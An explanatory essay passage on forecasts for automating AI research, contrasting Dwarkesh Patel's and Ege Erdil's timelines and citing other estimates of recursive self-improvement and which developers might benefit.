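This is evidence against the ideas that automated research will produce only small refinements and that a large discovery must belong to one developer. Models of similar ability may become able to solve the same problem at about the same time, just as several companies produced reasoning models once their base models were strong enough.

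The same may not happen in AI research itself. The hypothesis was famous and precisely stated, so both companies knew what to look for, and a computer could check the answer with little computing power. Nobody can state the goal of finding a better way to train AI as precisely, and testing a new method takes more computing power. Companies also gain prestige by publishing mathematics but have good reason to hide a better training method. We would therefore hear about it when two developers make the same mathematical discovery, but might not when only one of them has a better training method.

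### Two years or fourteen

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

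Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Other forecasts also vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%.

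Patel and Erdil disagree mainly about timing, which affects who could benefit from private research by agents. If Patel's dates are right, today's leading developers will probably be the first to automate AI research, using chips they already own or have ordered. Their rivals would have another fourteen years to overtake them if automation came at Erdil's median date.
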